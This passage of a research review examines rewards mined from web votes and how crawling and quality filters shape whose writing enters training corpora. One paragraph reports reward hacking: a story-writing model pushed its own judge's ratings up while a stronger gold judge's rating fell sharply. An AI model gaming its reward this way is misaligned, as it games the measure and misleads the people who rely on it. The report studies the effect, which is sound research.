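Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by rewriting both answers in each pair to the same length and format, then having several people compare them. If style was the obstacle, the loss should now fall as training data grows. If people really disagree, the loss should stay flat, and raters should disagree with one another about as often as they disagree with the model's predictions. A model given each rater's community should then predict better than one without that information. If raters are simply making mistakes, they should change their minds once someone points out the error.

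Wang and colleagues used an existing Qwen reward model to find pairs of Stack Exchange answers where the model scored the lower-voted answer higher, then trained new models on those pairs alone. The new models picked the wrong answer on RewardBench about 80 to 84 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the disputed votes express genuine preferences rather than noise, and argue against filtering them out.

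The experiment can't show that, however. If every vote had been random, the existing model would have disputed about half of them, and each disputed pair would still have taught the opposite of that model's preferences. The result does show how strongly a filtering model's preferences can affect the result of training. When Wang and colleagues removed the disputed pairs from the Quora data, the RewardBench score from training on it rose from 69.0 to 85.4, slightly above the score for unfiltered Stack Exchange data. Much of that improvement may have come from the filtering model rather than from Quora's voters.

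This preference has practical uses. Starting from the largest WorldPM model raised the accuracy of a reward model later trained on about 7,000 human comparisons from 60.8 to 69.3 per cent on RM-Bench's coding questions. Alibaba's team also added WorldPM to its internal training process. The resulting chatbot's creative writing score on an in-house test rose from 73.5 to 78.1, although most of the votes behind the reward concerned programming and mathematics.

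### What a vote measures

Votes partly measure approval, but only people who see an answer can vote on it, and they usually see its current score too. A high-scoring answer might attract more upvotes because it is good or because readers follow the crowd, and ordinary vote records aren't enough to separate the two effects.

In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran a randomised experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to start with one upvote, one downvote or no added vote. MIT News reports that the next person to see a comment with an added upvote was 32 per cent more likely to rate it favourably, and that its final rating was 25 per cent higher on average. According to the review *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, an added downvote drew more downvotes, but also enough upvotes from readers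 who seemed to be correcting it that the net effect was close to zero.

The added votes worked at least partly by changing users' opinions, since the same groups of users gave a different share of upvotes. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a summary on his website, says the team found little evidence that the added votes attracted a more generous group of voters.

Herding like this can reverse a preference pair. Suppose two answers would normally finish with 8 and 9 votes. If a friend of the writer upvotes the first answer straight away and it gains the average 25 per cent, it finishes with 10 and becomes the chosen response. Luck of this kind averages out, but early voters may be mostly regulars with similar tastes, and later voters would then amplify those tastes.

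It is uncertain how much this matters for WorldPM. In the experiment, upvotes led to more upvotes for comments on news stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not information technology, which is closer to much of Stack Exchange. Readers also can't usually test a claim in a news comment by running code, as they can with some Stack Exchange answers.

Timing is easier to correct for. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), a dataset for judging fiction, uses pairs of stories from WritingPrompts, a Reddit community where users write stories in response to a prompt. An earlier story has more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues kept a pair only if the later story had more votes. They also required at least 10 upvotes for each story and a clear gap between the two. The longer story still had more votes in 65 per cent of the remaining pairs, so the team removed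 pairs until length no longer predicted which story had more.

These rules discarded most of the data but improved the reward. A small model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at 65 per cent accuracy. With the timing rule but no length balancing, 1.03 million pairs gave 70 per cent, and the model usually preferred the longer story. The final set of 43,827 pairs did better than either. The test pairs had passed through the same filters, which favoured the final set, but the comparison still suggests that raw vote counts reflect much besides readers' opinions of the writing. Wang and colleagues describe no timing or length rule for building their pairs.

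Fein and colleagues also tested their reward model with people who were not Reddit voters. They had OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowdworkers in the US and UK compared the stories the reward model ranked best and worst. The workers preferred the top-ranked story 57 per cent of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41 per cent. So Reddit votes predict other readers' tastes only weakly, even when the reward model scores the stories far apart. Fein and colleagues say their benchmark reflects the tastes of Reddit's users, who are disproportionately male and educated.

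### Different communities, different norms

Reddit is divided into communities called subreddits, each with its own rules and regulars. In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) studied 16,000 highly upvoted comments from 80 subreddits. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to name up to three qualities that might explain each comment's success, then grouped the results into 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022. Only humour and relatability appeared in at least three-quarters of the subreddits in both years. Conciseness reached that share in 2016 but not in 2022.

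About half of the 2016 comments carried the humour label, compared with about a third of those from 2022. These figures depend on GPT-4o's guesses about why people voted. Two human annotators checked a sample and found that 77 per cent of the qualities the model named were present in the comments, but this doesn't prove that voters cared about them.

Park, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ValueScope*, came closer to isolating the effect of style. They trained a model on real votes to predict how a given subreddit would receive a comment. They then used a language model to change the style of comments, such as their formality, while keeping the content the same, and compared the predicted votes. Across 13 subreddits, they found that even closely related communities had very different norms. The science forum r/askscience favoured very supportive comments much more strongly than its parody, r/shittyaskscience.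 Nobody voted on the rewritten comments, so the results depend on the accuracy of the predictions. The same method, applied to a reward model, would show which community's style the reward favours.

A reward trained on several communities has to combine such norms. Suppose 90 per cent of the pairs come from a forum where the more formal answer wins 80 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent from one where the casual answer wins 80 per cent of the time. If the prompt reveals the forum, the model can learn both norms. If it doesn't, the formal answer wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of the time, and an ideal reward model scores it about 1.05 higher than the casual one. The smaller forum's members would then get formal answers, even though their votes were in the training data. Most of WorldPM's content comes from the programming and mathematics boards, and more than 170 others supply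 the rest.

Even within a single forum, minority patterns take longer to learn. Early in training, the WorldPM models were right about 82 per cent of the time when the longer answer had won, but only 57 per cent of the time when the shorter one had. Accuracy then rose gradually where the shorter answer had won and stayed about the same where the longer one had. These results only cover length, but models could also be slow to learn other less common norms, such as those of dialect or culture, especially from a smaller dataset.

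### A reward from Reddit stories in 2026

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used votes on Reddit stories to train models that write fiction. Their reward models are generative, so they write out which of two stories is better instead of giving each a score. The researchers trained a large judge, called Gold, on 21,000 pairs from LitBench, and it agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of 1,000 other pairs. Gold then labelled about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories to train smaller judges. These judges compared new stories by the writing models, and training made the winning stories more likely.

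No Reddit user voted on the new stories, and each step can lose some of the information in the original votes. One of the smaller judges agreed with Gold 83 per cent of the time. If its errors were independent of Gold's, it would agree with the Reddit votes only about 69 per cent of the time. The errors are probably not independent, since all the judges came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and may share preferences that did not come from Reddit.

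Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with Gold more often on human-written stories than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet in seven of eight comparisons, writing models trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating from Gold. In one run with a reasoning judge, that judge's rating of the writing model kept rising late in training, while Gold's rating fell from 803 to 502. The model was apparently writing stories that its own judge rated highly but Gold did not, a typical case of reward hacking.

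A high rating from Gold did not guarantee variety either. In one of the successful settings, 94 per cent of the stories began with the same line. Yet when Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs from the Reddit data, they found that the winning stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. Reddit's readers would presumably tire of a repeated opening, but a judge that sees only two stories at a time cannot detect the repetition.

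The researchers did not ask people to compare the stories, so it is also unclear whether people would prefer the ones that Gold rated highly. In a small check, the researchers used a different Qwen3 model to compare stories from the two kinds of training. It chose the story from training with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

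## Who writes the web text that gets used

A reward mined from the web can draw only on text that someone wrote, posted on an open page and left where a crawler could find it. Each step leaves some people out, often the same people.

### Who is online, and who posts

About 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, according to the United Nations agency for digital technologies (ITU, 2026). The share is 93 per cent in high-income countries and 32 per cent in low-income ones. The gaps between urban and rural areas (82 and 63 per cent) and between men and women (79 and 74 per cent) are smaller.

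People can be online without writing for the open web. Someone with an expensive, limited phone plan may send messages but never start a blog. ITU puts the median price of a basic mobile data plan at 6.1 per cent of income per head in the least developed countries, compared with 1.2 per cent worldwide. Prices are only indirect evidence, but they suggest a gap in who posts beyond the gap in who is online.

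Even among people with good internet connections, most sites have far more readers than writers. Wikipedia is one example. Its editors are less likely than the general population to come from rural areas, and Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing a lasting gender imbalance among them. An Anglo-American perspective dominates the English edition. Seven of its ten most-mentioned people are US presidents, and the only woman among the ten is Queen Victoria.

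The same team reports that in 2016, 71 per cent of Reddit users were male and 59 per cent were aged 18 to 29. Some 43 per cent called themselves liberal and 19 per cent conservative. These figures are ten years old and cover all users. The people who post or vote may differ from the rest, and a reward trained on votes is based only on their activity.

Reddit's users, who are mostly young and male, have also shaped corpora that they didn't write. To train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, OpenAI collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. The most common sources in OpenWebText, an open copy of that corpus, are British and American news outlets. Newsrooms are also unrepresentative. In 2018, members of racial minorities made up 37 per cent of the US population but 17 per cent of newsroom staff.

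### The languages of Common Crawl

English has a much larger share of the web than of the world's speakers, but the size of the gap depends on what researchers count. The table combines five sources. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, lists speaker numbers beside page shares from Common Crawl's March 2026 crawl. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the language labels in the August 2026 crawl and counts only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) counts whole sites. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) measures the datasets that developers share on Hugging Face. The population total used for the first row is calculated from ITU's figures.

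| What is counted | English share |
|---|---|
| People who speak it, including as a second language | about 18% |
| Common Crawl pages labelled English, March 2026 | 41% |
| Common Crawl pages with English only, August 2026 | 36% |
| Common Crawl pages with at least some English, August 2026 | 61% |
| Websites, August 2026 | 49.5% |
| Volume of datasets on Hugging Face, December 2025 | 57% |

A quarter of the pages in the August crawl mix English with another language, so the English share is 36 per cent if mixed pages don't count as English and 61 per cent if they do.

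German is more overrepresented than English relative to its number of speakers. About 135 million people, or 1.6 per cent of the world's population, speak German, but 6.0 per cent of pages in the March crawl are in German. That is 3.7 times its share of people, compared with 2.3 times for English. Spanish has several times as many speakers as German, yet W3Techs finds each language on about 6 per cent of websites. The number of pages in a language seems to depend on how wealthy and connected its speakers are, as well as how many there are.

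The counts are less reliable for languages with the smallest shares. *M-GATE* warns that shares for languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya, are probably too low, because the software that identifies languages is biased against them.

A page's language doesn't reveal where its writer lives. Ugwuanyi (2026) argues in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* that Common Crawl and Wikipedia overrepresent formal English from countries such as Britain and the United States. The argument is plausible, but it relies on earlier scholarship, not a new count of pages by country. Such a count would be hard. Common Crawl can map addresses ending in .de or .ng to a region, but not those ending in .com or .net. Generic endings like .com and .net accounted for 55 per cent of page addresses in one 2025 crawl.

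### How the crawler chooses pages

Common Crawl's October 2026 release contains 2.16 billion pages. The organisation emphasises that its archive is neither the entire web nor a representative sample, according to Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024). In Baack's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), Common Crawl's main engineer calls the archive's coverage of all web addresses "very, very small".

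Common Crawl's release notes describe one crawl that started from the homepages of the top 60 million hosts and domains and followed links for up to six steps. (A domain is a registered name such as example.org, and a host is one address within it, such as blog.example.org.) The crawl also started from 2 million sitemap pages, which list a site's contents, and from 2 million pages in 130 less-represented languages.

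To decide which hosts to visit and how deeply, Common Crawl relies mainly on a measure called harmonic centrality, according to Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, a study from the Common Crawl Foundation. The measure adds up how close every other host is:

centrality of a host = sum, over all other hosts, of 1 / (links on the shortest path from that host)

Suppose a plumber's blog has a single incoming link, from a newspaper that 10,000 other hosts link to. The newspaper is one step away and adds 1 point. The other hosts are two steps away and add half a point each, so the blog scores at least 5,001. A tenants' forum scores 20 if its only incoming links are from 20 neighbourhood sites that no other hosts link to. This example is invented, but it shows why one link from a famous site can count for more than many links from obscure ones. Sites in a community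 that mostly link to one another will score low even if they are busy.

Ostendorff simulated visiting hosts in order of centrality, using about 3 million pages from a 2024 crawl. When the simulated crawl could fetch only a tenth of the pages, this order reached roughly half as many top-level domains (endings such as .com or .de) as random order. Depending on the quality filter, it collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages.

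The simulation probably exaggerates the effect of centrality, because it ranked hosts by centrality alone, whereas the real crawler also takes random samples and seeds from smaller languages. In the actual 2024 crawl, Common Crawl had already fetched nearly all the pages it knew of on most hosts. The simulation could only use pages that the crawler had found, so it can't measure how hard it is for a small site to be discovered, which may be the larger obstacle.

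The crawler also misses some pages it knows about. The Pew Research Center notes that sites requiring payment or a login are probably underrepresented in the archive. Site owners can also ask crawlers to stay away, and Common Crawl says it respects such requests.

Common Crawl is trying to widen its coverage. Its Web Languages Project asks speakers of languages other than English to suggest sites, which it adds to its starting points. *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026) describes further work on overlooked languages. Better starting points help the crawler find existing sites it has missed, but they can't supply text that people never put on an open page.

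Successive crawls also return to many of the same pages. The February 2026 crawl held 2.1 billion pages, of which 626 million were new (Common Crawl, 2026), so about 70 per cent had been visited before. A developer who merges several crawls without removing duplicates will count the same writers several times.

### How few sites supply the text

Gururangan and colleagues found that 1 per cent of OpenWebText's roughly 311,000 domains supply 75 per cent of its documents. The ten largest sources, which include the BBC, *The Guardian* and *The New York Times*, supply about a tenth of the corpus.

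Common Crawl itself is less concentrated. Visokay and colleagues ranked its domains by PageRank, a score that depends on how many domains link to a site and how well linked those domains are. In August 2026, the top 1 per cent of domains held 29 per cent of pages. The rest belonged mostly to small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, including a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville.

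Part of the gap between the two figures comes from the method, because one ranks domains by documents and the other by links. Ranking Common Crawl's domains by page count would give a figure higher than 29 per cent. Still, Reddit's users probably account for much of the concentration in OpenWebText, since they tend to link to the same few outlets. A developer who selects pages from a broad crawl by popularity can end up with a narrow corpus.

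Concentration by domain differs from concentration by author. Tumblr is one domain with a very large number of writers. A newspaper's domain also has many writers, but editors and a style guide make their prose more alike. One company can publish near-identical text on fifty domains. Of the three, the newspaper may give a reward model the narrowest range of styles, even though it employs hundreds of people.

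### People, documents and tokens

Modest differences in access, posting and crawling multiply. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 people, one in high-income countries and one in low-income countries. The access rates come from ITU, and every other rate is invented for illustration.

| Step | High-income group | Low-income group | Low-income share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
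| Online (93% and 32%) | 930 | 320 | 26% |
| Post on open pages (10% and 5%) | 93 | 16 | 15% |
| Pages written (20 each) | 1,860 | 320 | 15% |
| Pages crawled (50% and 25%) | 930 | 80 | 8% |
| Tokens (600 and 400 a page) | 558,000 | 32,000 | 5% |

None of the invented rates differs between the groups by more than a factor of two, but the high-income group ends up with more than 17 times as many tokens as the low-income group. The low-income group makes up half of the people, 8 per cent of the documents and 5 per cent of the tokens. All three figures are correct, but an audit that reports only one of them can make the corpus look fairer or more skewed than the others would.

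The choice of unit matters for a reward because each method counts text differently. With the fixed-length chunks that Fan and colleagues used, a page ten times as long supplies about ten times as many prompts, so people who write long pages have more influence on the reward. In a vote-based reward, each pair of answers counts once, whatever their length. Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, break words in some languages into more pieces than words in others, so those languages look larger when measured in tokens than in words.

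None of these methods counts how many people wrote the pages. The 80 crawled pages from the low-income group might come from 16 people with five pages each, or mostly from one prolific blogger, in which case the reward would encode that person's habits as the group's. Adding more pages from the same blogger would raise the group's share of the corpus without representing anyone else in the group.

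### Machines as a further author

Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, a growing share of web text has come from language models. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24 per cent of the pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the share rose by about 8 percentage points a year.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimate 33 per cent for English-only pages, although both teams sampled Common Crawl and used the same detector, Open Pangram.

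The two teams seem to have set the detector to different levels of strictness. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, it flagged about 1 per cent of the .com pages in the Pew sample. In Visokay and colleagues' crawls from before 2022, it flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages. A stricter setting raises fewer false alarms but misses more AI text. The teams also reported their results differently. The Pew researchers gave the share of pages the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues used a statistical model to correct for its errors.

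The basic correction starts from a simple sum:

share flagged = AI share × detection rate + human share × false-alarm rate

To see how much the errors matter, suppose that AI had a part in exactly 25 per cent of pages in each of three groups:

| Pages | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 72% | 4.5% | 21% |
| English and another language | 72% | 28.5% | 39% |
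| No English | 36% | 1% | 10% |

The 25 per cent is invented, and the 1 per cent is the rate the researchers aimed for on test texts. The other rates come from their tests, assuming the detector finds AI text as well on bilingual pages as on English ones. Judging by the raw flags, AI text would seem about four times as common on bilingual pages as on pages without English, even though the true shares are equal.

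After correction, the estimated share of pages that were AI-written in August 2026 is 33 per cent for English-only pages, 20 per cent for bilingual pages and 17 per cent for pages without English. The last figure is the least certain. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages absent from the texts used to check the detectors, so nobody knows how often the detector is wrong about them. The overall estimate may also be somewhat low, because the two detectors in the model tend to miss the same AI-written texts.

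These errors could also remove human writing from a corpus. A developer who dropped every flagged page would have lost 28.5 per cent of the bilingual pages from before 2022, nearly all of them presumably written by people. Visokay and colleagues suspect that site templates caused many of the false alarms. Filtering by vocabulary would carry a similar risk. The Pew researchers list "delve" among words typical of AI writing, but in the news corpus that Ugwuanyi checked, "delve into" is most frequent in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India.

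AI text appears on 27.5 per cent of pages in the least-linked group of domains and 11.6 per cent in the best-linked group. The share also varies by domain ending, at 29.5 per cent for .com and about 6 per cent for .edu and .gov. Sampling more pages from obscure sites, which might once have been a straightforward way to include more people, now also brings in more AI text. Sampling from well-linked sites adds text from the institutions and publishers that already dominate.

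Machine-generated text has distinctive stylistic patterns. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes were about twice as frequent in 2026 as in 2023, and Oxford commas 63 per cent more frequent. Chatbot text can also introduce earlier annotators' preferences into a web-mined reward, as a tuned backbone can.

The effect should depend on the type of reward, as it does for language varieties. A log-likelihood reward will favour the machine style more as that style becomes more common, while an ideal reward trained on in-batch comparisons would favour it only after machine-written prompts. This is an inference from the training objectives and is worth testing on a reward model trained on recent pages.

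### Pages without authors

Most web pages carry no reliable information about who wrote them. Even publication dates are scarce; the Pew Research Center found them in the code of only 10 to 15 per cent of pages. Researchers can count the languages, domains and words in a corpus, but they generally can't tell how many people wrote it, or work out the writers' gender, income or first language. A byline helps only a little, because it may be a pseudonym and doesn't show how much an editor or a chatbot changed the text.

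Taking a larger sample from Common Crawl doesn't correct for the pages it misses. Visokay and colleagues report a narrow range of uncertainty, from 22.9 to 24.4 per cent, for the share of pages with AI text, but this range applies only to pages that Common Crawl can reach. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) points out that Common Crawl's statistics describe what each crawl contains without modelling what it samples from. There is therefore no margin of error for how far the archive differs from the whole web, let alone from the people who use the web.

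One way around the problem is to start with writers whose background is partly known. Gururangan and colleagues used high school newspapers in their filter study because they could match each school's address to census data. The match described the school's neighbourhood but not the individual student, and a teacher may have edited the article. Scoring texts like these with a web-mined reward would show which communities' writing the reward favours, even though nobody can tell how much of its training text those communities wrote.

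## Whose text the quality filters keep

Developers throw away most of what a crawler collects. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), an early example, was built from a Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. It kept 156 billion of the snapshot's 1.4 trillion tokens of English text, or 11 per cent, as Dodge, Sap and colleagues report in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). A reward mined from such a corpus can reflect only the pages that passed the filters.

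### How a filter scores a page

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which rejects any page containing a listed word. C4's builders used a public list originally made to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes "sex", so it can exclude a clinic's advice page along with pornography. C4's builders also dropped pages with fewer than five sentences and removed lines that didn't end in punctuation.

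A language identifier estimates the probability that a page is in English, and the developer removes pages that score below a chosen cutoff. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists cutoffs from 0.50 to 0.99 in well-known projects. A strict cutoff may exclude an English page that includes a few paragraphs of Korean.

OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 compares pages with reference texts. It is a logistic regression, which gives each word or short phrase a weight and adds up the weights on the page:

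P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s = a constant + the sum of the weights

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with s in place of the gap between two rewards, so s = 1 again gives 0.73. In an ideal classifier, s is a constant plus the logarithm of the page's probability among the reference texts divided by its probability on the ordinary web. A reward model would learn this ratio too if its chosen responses were reference texts and its rejected ones were random web pages. A quality filter is therefore a crude web-mined reward, and later rewards are learned from the text it lets through.

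A perplexity filter instead uses a language model trained on a reference corpus, usually Wikipedia, and keeps the pages whose wording that model predicts well. It works much like a log-likelihood reward.

Educational-value classifiers are trained on a language model's ratings. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used corpus, Meta's Llama 3 rated a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Running Llama 3 on the whole web would cost too much, so the developers trained a much smaller model to imitate its ratings. They then kept the pages that the smaller model scored at least 3.

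### What the blocklist removed from C4

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version built without the blocklist. The list removed 8 per cent of the pages (about 30 million of 395 million) but 21 per cent of the tokens. The removed pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with 430 for the pages that stayed, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

The team sorted 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. When the researchers read a sample of removed pages, 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of these pages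 were the kind the list was meant to remove, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

To estimate whose English the list removed, the team used a tool trained on 60 million tweets and US census data to label each page's dialect. The list removed 42 per cent of the pages labelled African American Language, 32 per cent of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2 per cent of those labelled White-aligned English.

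These labels are rough, since web pages differ from tweets. There may also be some circularity, because the blocklist includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, and a page containing it may be more likely both to get the AAL label and to fail the filter. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists, partly because whether a word is offensive depends on who is using it.

Dropping the blocklist would not have made C4 representative, however. Only 0.07 per cent of the pages in C4 are labelled AAL, and the removal rates imply that the share would have been about 0.11 per cent without the blocklist. Most of the shortage must have other causes, such as what people posted, what the crawler reached, what the other filters kept, or the tool's failure to recognise AAL on web pages.

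### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

For their study of school newspapers, Gururangan and colleagues first rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's description. Their good examples were 240 million words drawn equally from Wikipedia, a collection of books and OpenWebText, a corpus of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their bad examples were 240 million words picked at random from Common Crawl, though nobody had judged those pages to be bad. The filter classified the two sets with 91.7 per cent accuracy.

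They then ran it on 910,000 articles that 1,410 US high schools had published between 2010 and 2019. For 968 of the schools, they used a regression to estimate the effect of each feature of the school and its area on the average score, holding the other features fixed. The table shows the significant results. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Feature | Coefficient | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rural share of the county's population | −0.069 | A fully rural county scores 6.9 points below a fully urban one |
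| Share of local adults with a bachelor's degree | +0.059 | 17 percentage points more graduates add 1 point |
| Median home value, per doubling | +0.010 | Each doubling adds 1 point |
| Number of students, per doubling | +0.006 | Each doubling adds 0.6 points |
| Public rather than private school | +0.015 | Public schools score 1.5 points higher |

Each effect is small, but they add up. For example, the model predicts a gap of 12 points between two schools. The first has 2,000 students and is in a fully urban county where 60 per cent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. The second has 500 students and is in a county that is 80 per cent rural, where 20 per cent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000.

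Even so, all the features together explain only 14 per cent of the variance in schools' average scores, so the filter is far from a simple detector of wealth. The features would explain less of the variation between individual articles, because articles from the same school also differ.

The role of wealth is also the least certain part of the result. When the team added the racial make-up of each school to the model, home values were no longer significant. When they added the county's Republican vote share instead, neither home values nor the rural share was significant. These features tend to occur together, so the data can't show which of them matters.

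In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and one about sport scored 25 points higher. Each doubling in length added 9 points, while using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5. The regression on schools didn't adjust for topic or length, so part of the gap between schools might arise because students at large urban schools write longer articles or write more about national politics. Their text would still be more likely to enter the corpus, but more because of genre and subject than dialect or skill.

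Gururangan and colleagues also checked the filter against other ideas of quality:

- **Factual accuracy.** They scored about 17,600 articles from news outlets that a media-rating site considered either reliable or unreliable. The scores of the two groups did not differ significantly.
- **Essay marks.** On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The exam question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored about 67 points above the baseline question, while essays on travelling in a group, which invite personal stories, scored 2 points below it.
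- **Literary prizes.** Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored lower than prize-winning non-fiction and novels, and even lower than fan fiction.

Because the filter fails these tests, "high quality" in a corpus description can't be taken to mean accurate or well written. The filter can still be useful, since OpenAI didn't build it to check facts or judge writing. The study doesn't measure how well it does its main job, removing spam, because none of the test texts was spam.

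### What website owners say about themselves

*AboutMe* extended this kind of audit from schools to the wider web. Lucy and colleagues found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used software to extract each owner's interests, occupation and location. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site.

The table shows four of the filters, all classifiers built the same way but with different reference texts. For each occupation, it gives the share of pages that would remain if a developer kept only the top-scoring tenth of all pages, and the share that would be lost if the developer dropped the lowest-scoring tenth. If occupation made no difference, every figure would be about 10 per cent.

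| Reference texts | Kept most often in the top tenth | Removed most often in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit (as for GPT-3) | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers 43%, game designers 39% | Home inspectors 31%, residential specialists 27% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
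| Wikipedia | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |

The choice of reference text affects whose pages a filter favors. Reddit's users link to pages about software and games, and Wikipedia has many articles on music and film. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower on average, although the relationship was small. Home inspectors' pages may often be advertisements, which a developer could reasonably want to drop, but such a filter would also give a low score to useful advice that reads like an advertisement.

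Nearly all the filters scored individuals' pages higher than organisations' pages, even within the same topic. Lucy and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. Also contrary to expectations, the team found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its gross domestic product.

Location did matter for language identification. One identifier, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe, partly because many of the Eastern Asian sites list industrial products. But Asian pages still scored lowest on all four identifiers after the team adjusted for topic and length. Some were in English but full of local names, which the software misclassified as another language. Others mixed languages or included a translation. Pages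 by people who write in two languages at once are therefore more likely to be missing from an English corpus, and a reward trained on what remains has fewer examples of how they write.

### The filters of 2025 and 2026

Developers of open models now often use newer filters than the ones in these audits. One comes from DataComp-LM (DCLM), a project for comparing training corpora. Like the GPT-3 filter, it is a classifier trained to separate good examples from random web pages. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), its good examples instead come from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of AI-written instructions and answers, and from top-voted answers on r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit community where people ask for simple explanations. A web page therefore scores well if it resembles a chatbot's answer or one that Reddit users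 upvoted. This means one online community's votes can influence a reward even if the reward itself uses no votes.

The other common choice is the FineWeb-Edu classifier, and some developers apply both. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, lists among its sources DCLM-Edu, a corpus of pages that passed the DCLM filter and then the educational one. The small model in *IMU-1* (2026) also trained on DCLM-Edu, with a minimum educational score of 2.75 early in training and 3.2 later. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that OLMo 2, another open model, used the DCLM classifier.

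Building such a filter for another language can be difficult. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes three classifiers for Arabic web text. On one test set, two of them identified none of the high-quality pages, even though their overall accuracy was high.

Less is known about commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier's *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers increasingly withhold details of their filters. The reports on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, for example, mention no method for removing harmful text from the training data.

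The evidence on whose writing filters exclude has not kept up with these changes. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, still cites the C4 audit and the school newspaper study. Research on the newer classifiers has looked at style and subject instead. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6 per cent of the pages went from failing the filter to passing it. Scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers changed more on average.

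Rewriting can make a page clearer, so some of the increase may be deserved. To check the language model's ratings, the researchers asked students to score 100 pages using the same instructions. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The gap is probably smaller on typical pages, because the scores of these 100 had changed unusually much after rewriting.

The results suggest that a mechanic's chatty post explaining a repair is less likely to pass than an encyclopaedia-style account of the same facts. The researchers also scored pages from 26 subject areas. Science scored among the highest, and a cutoff of 3 or 4 left some areas heavily overrepresented.

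### English filters in other languages

Most research on quality filters concerns English. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues described a way to reuse the results for other languages. They translated about 5 million pages from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, and trained a small network to predict these scores from the original pages. The network can also score pages in languages that were not in its training data.

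This approach could spread English-speaking standards to the rest of the web, so the team tested what the resulting models knew about other cultures. In one test, they trained separate models in Chinese, Japanese, French and Portuguese on pages selected by the adapted FineWeb-Edu filter. These models averaged 36.0 per cent on questions about regional knowledge, compared with 35.3 per cent for models trained with a filter built from multilingual examples.

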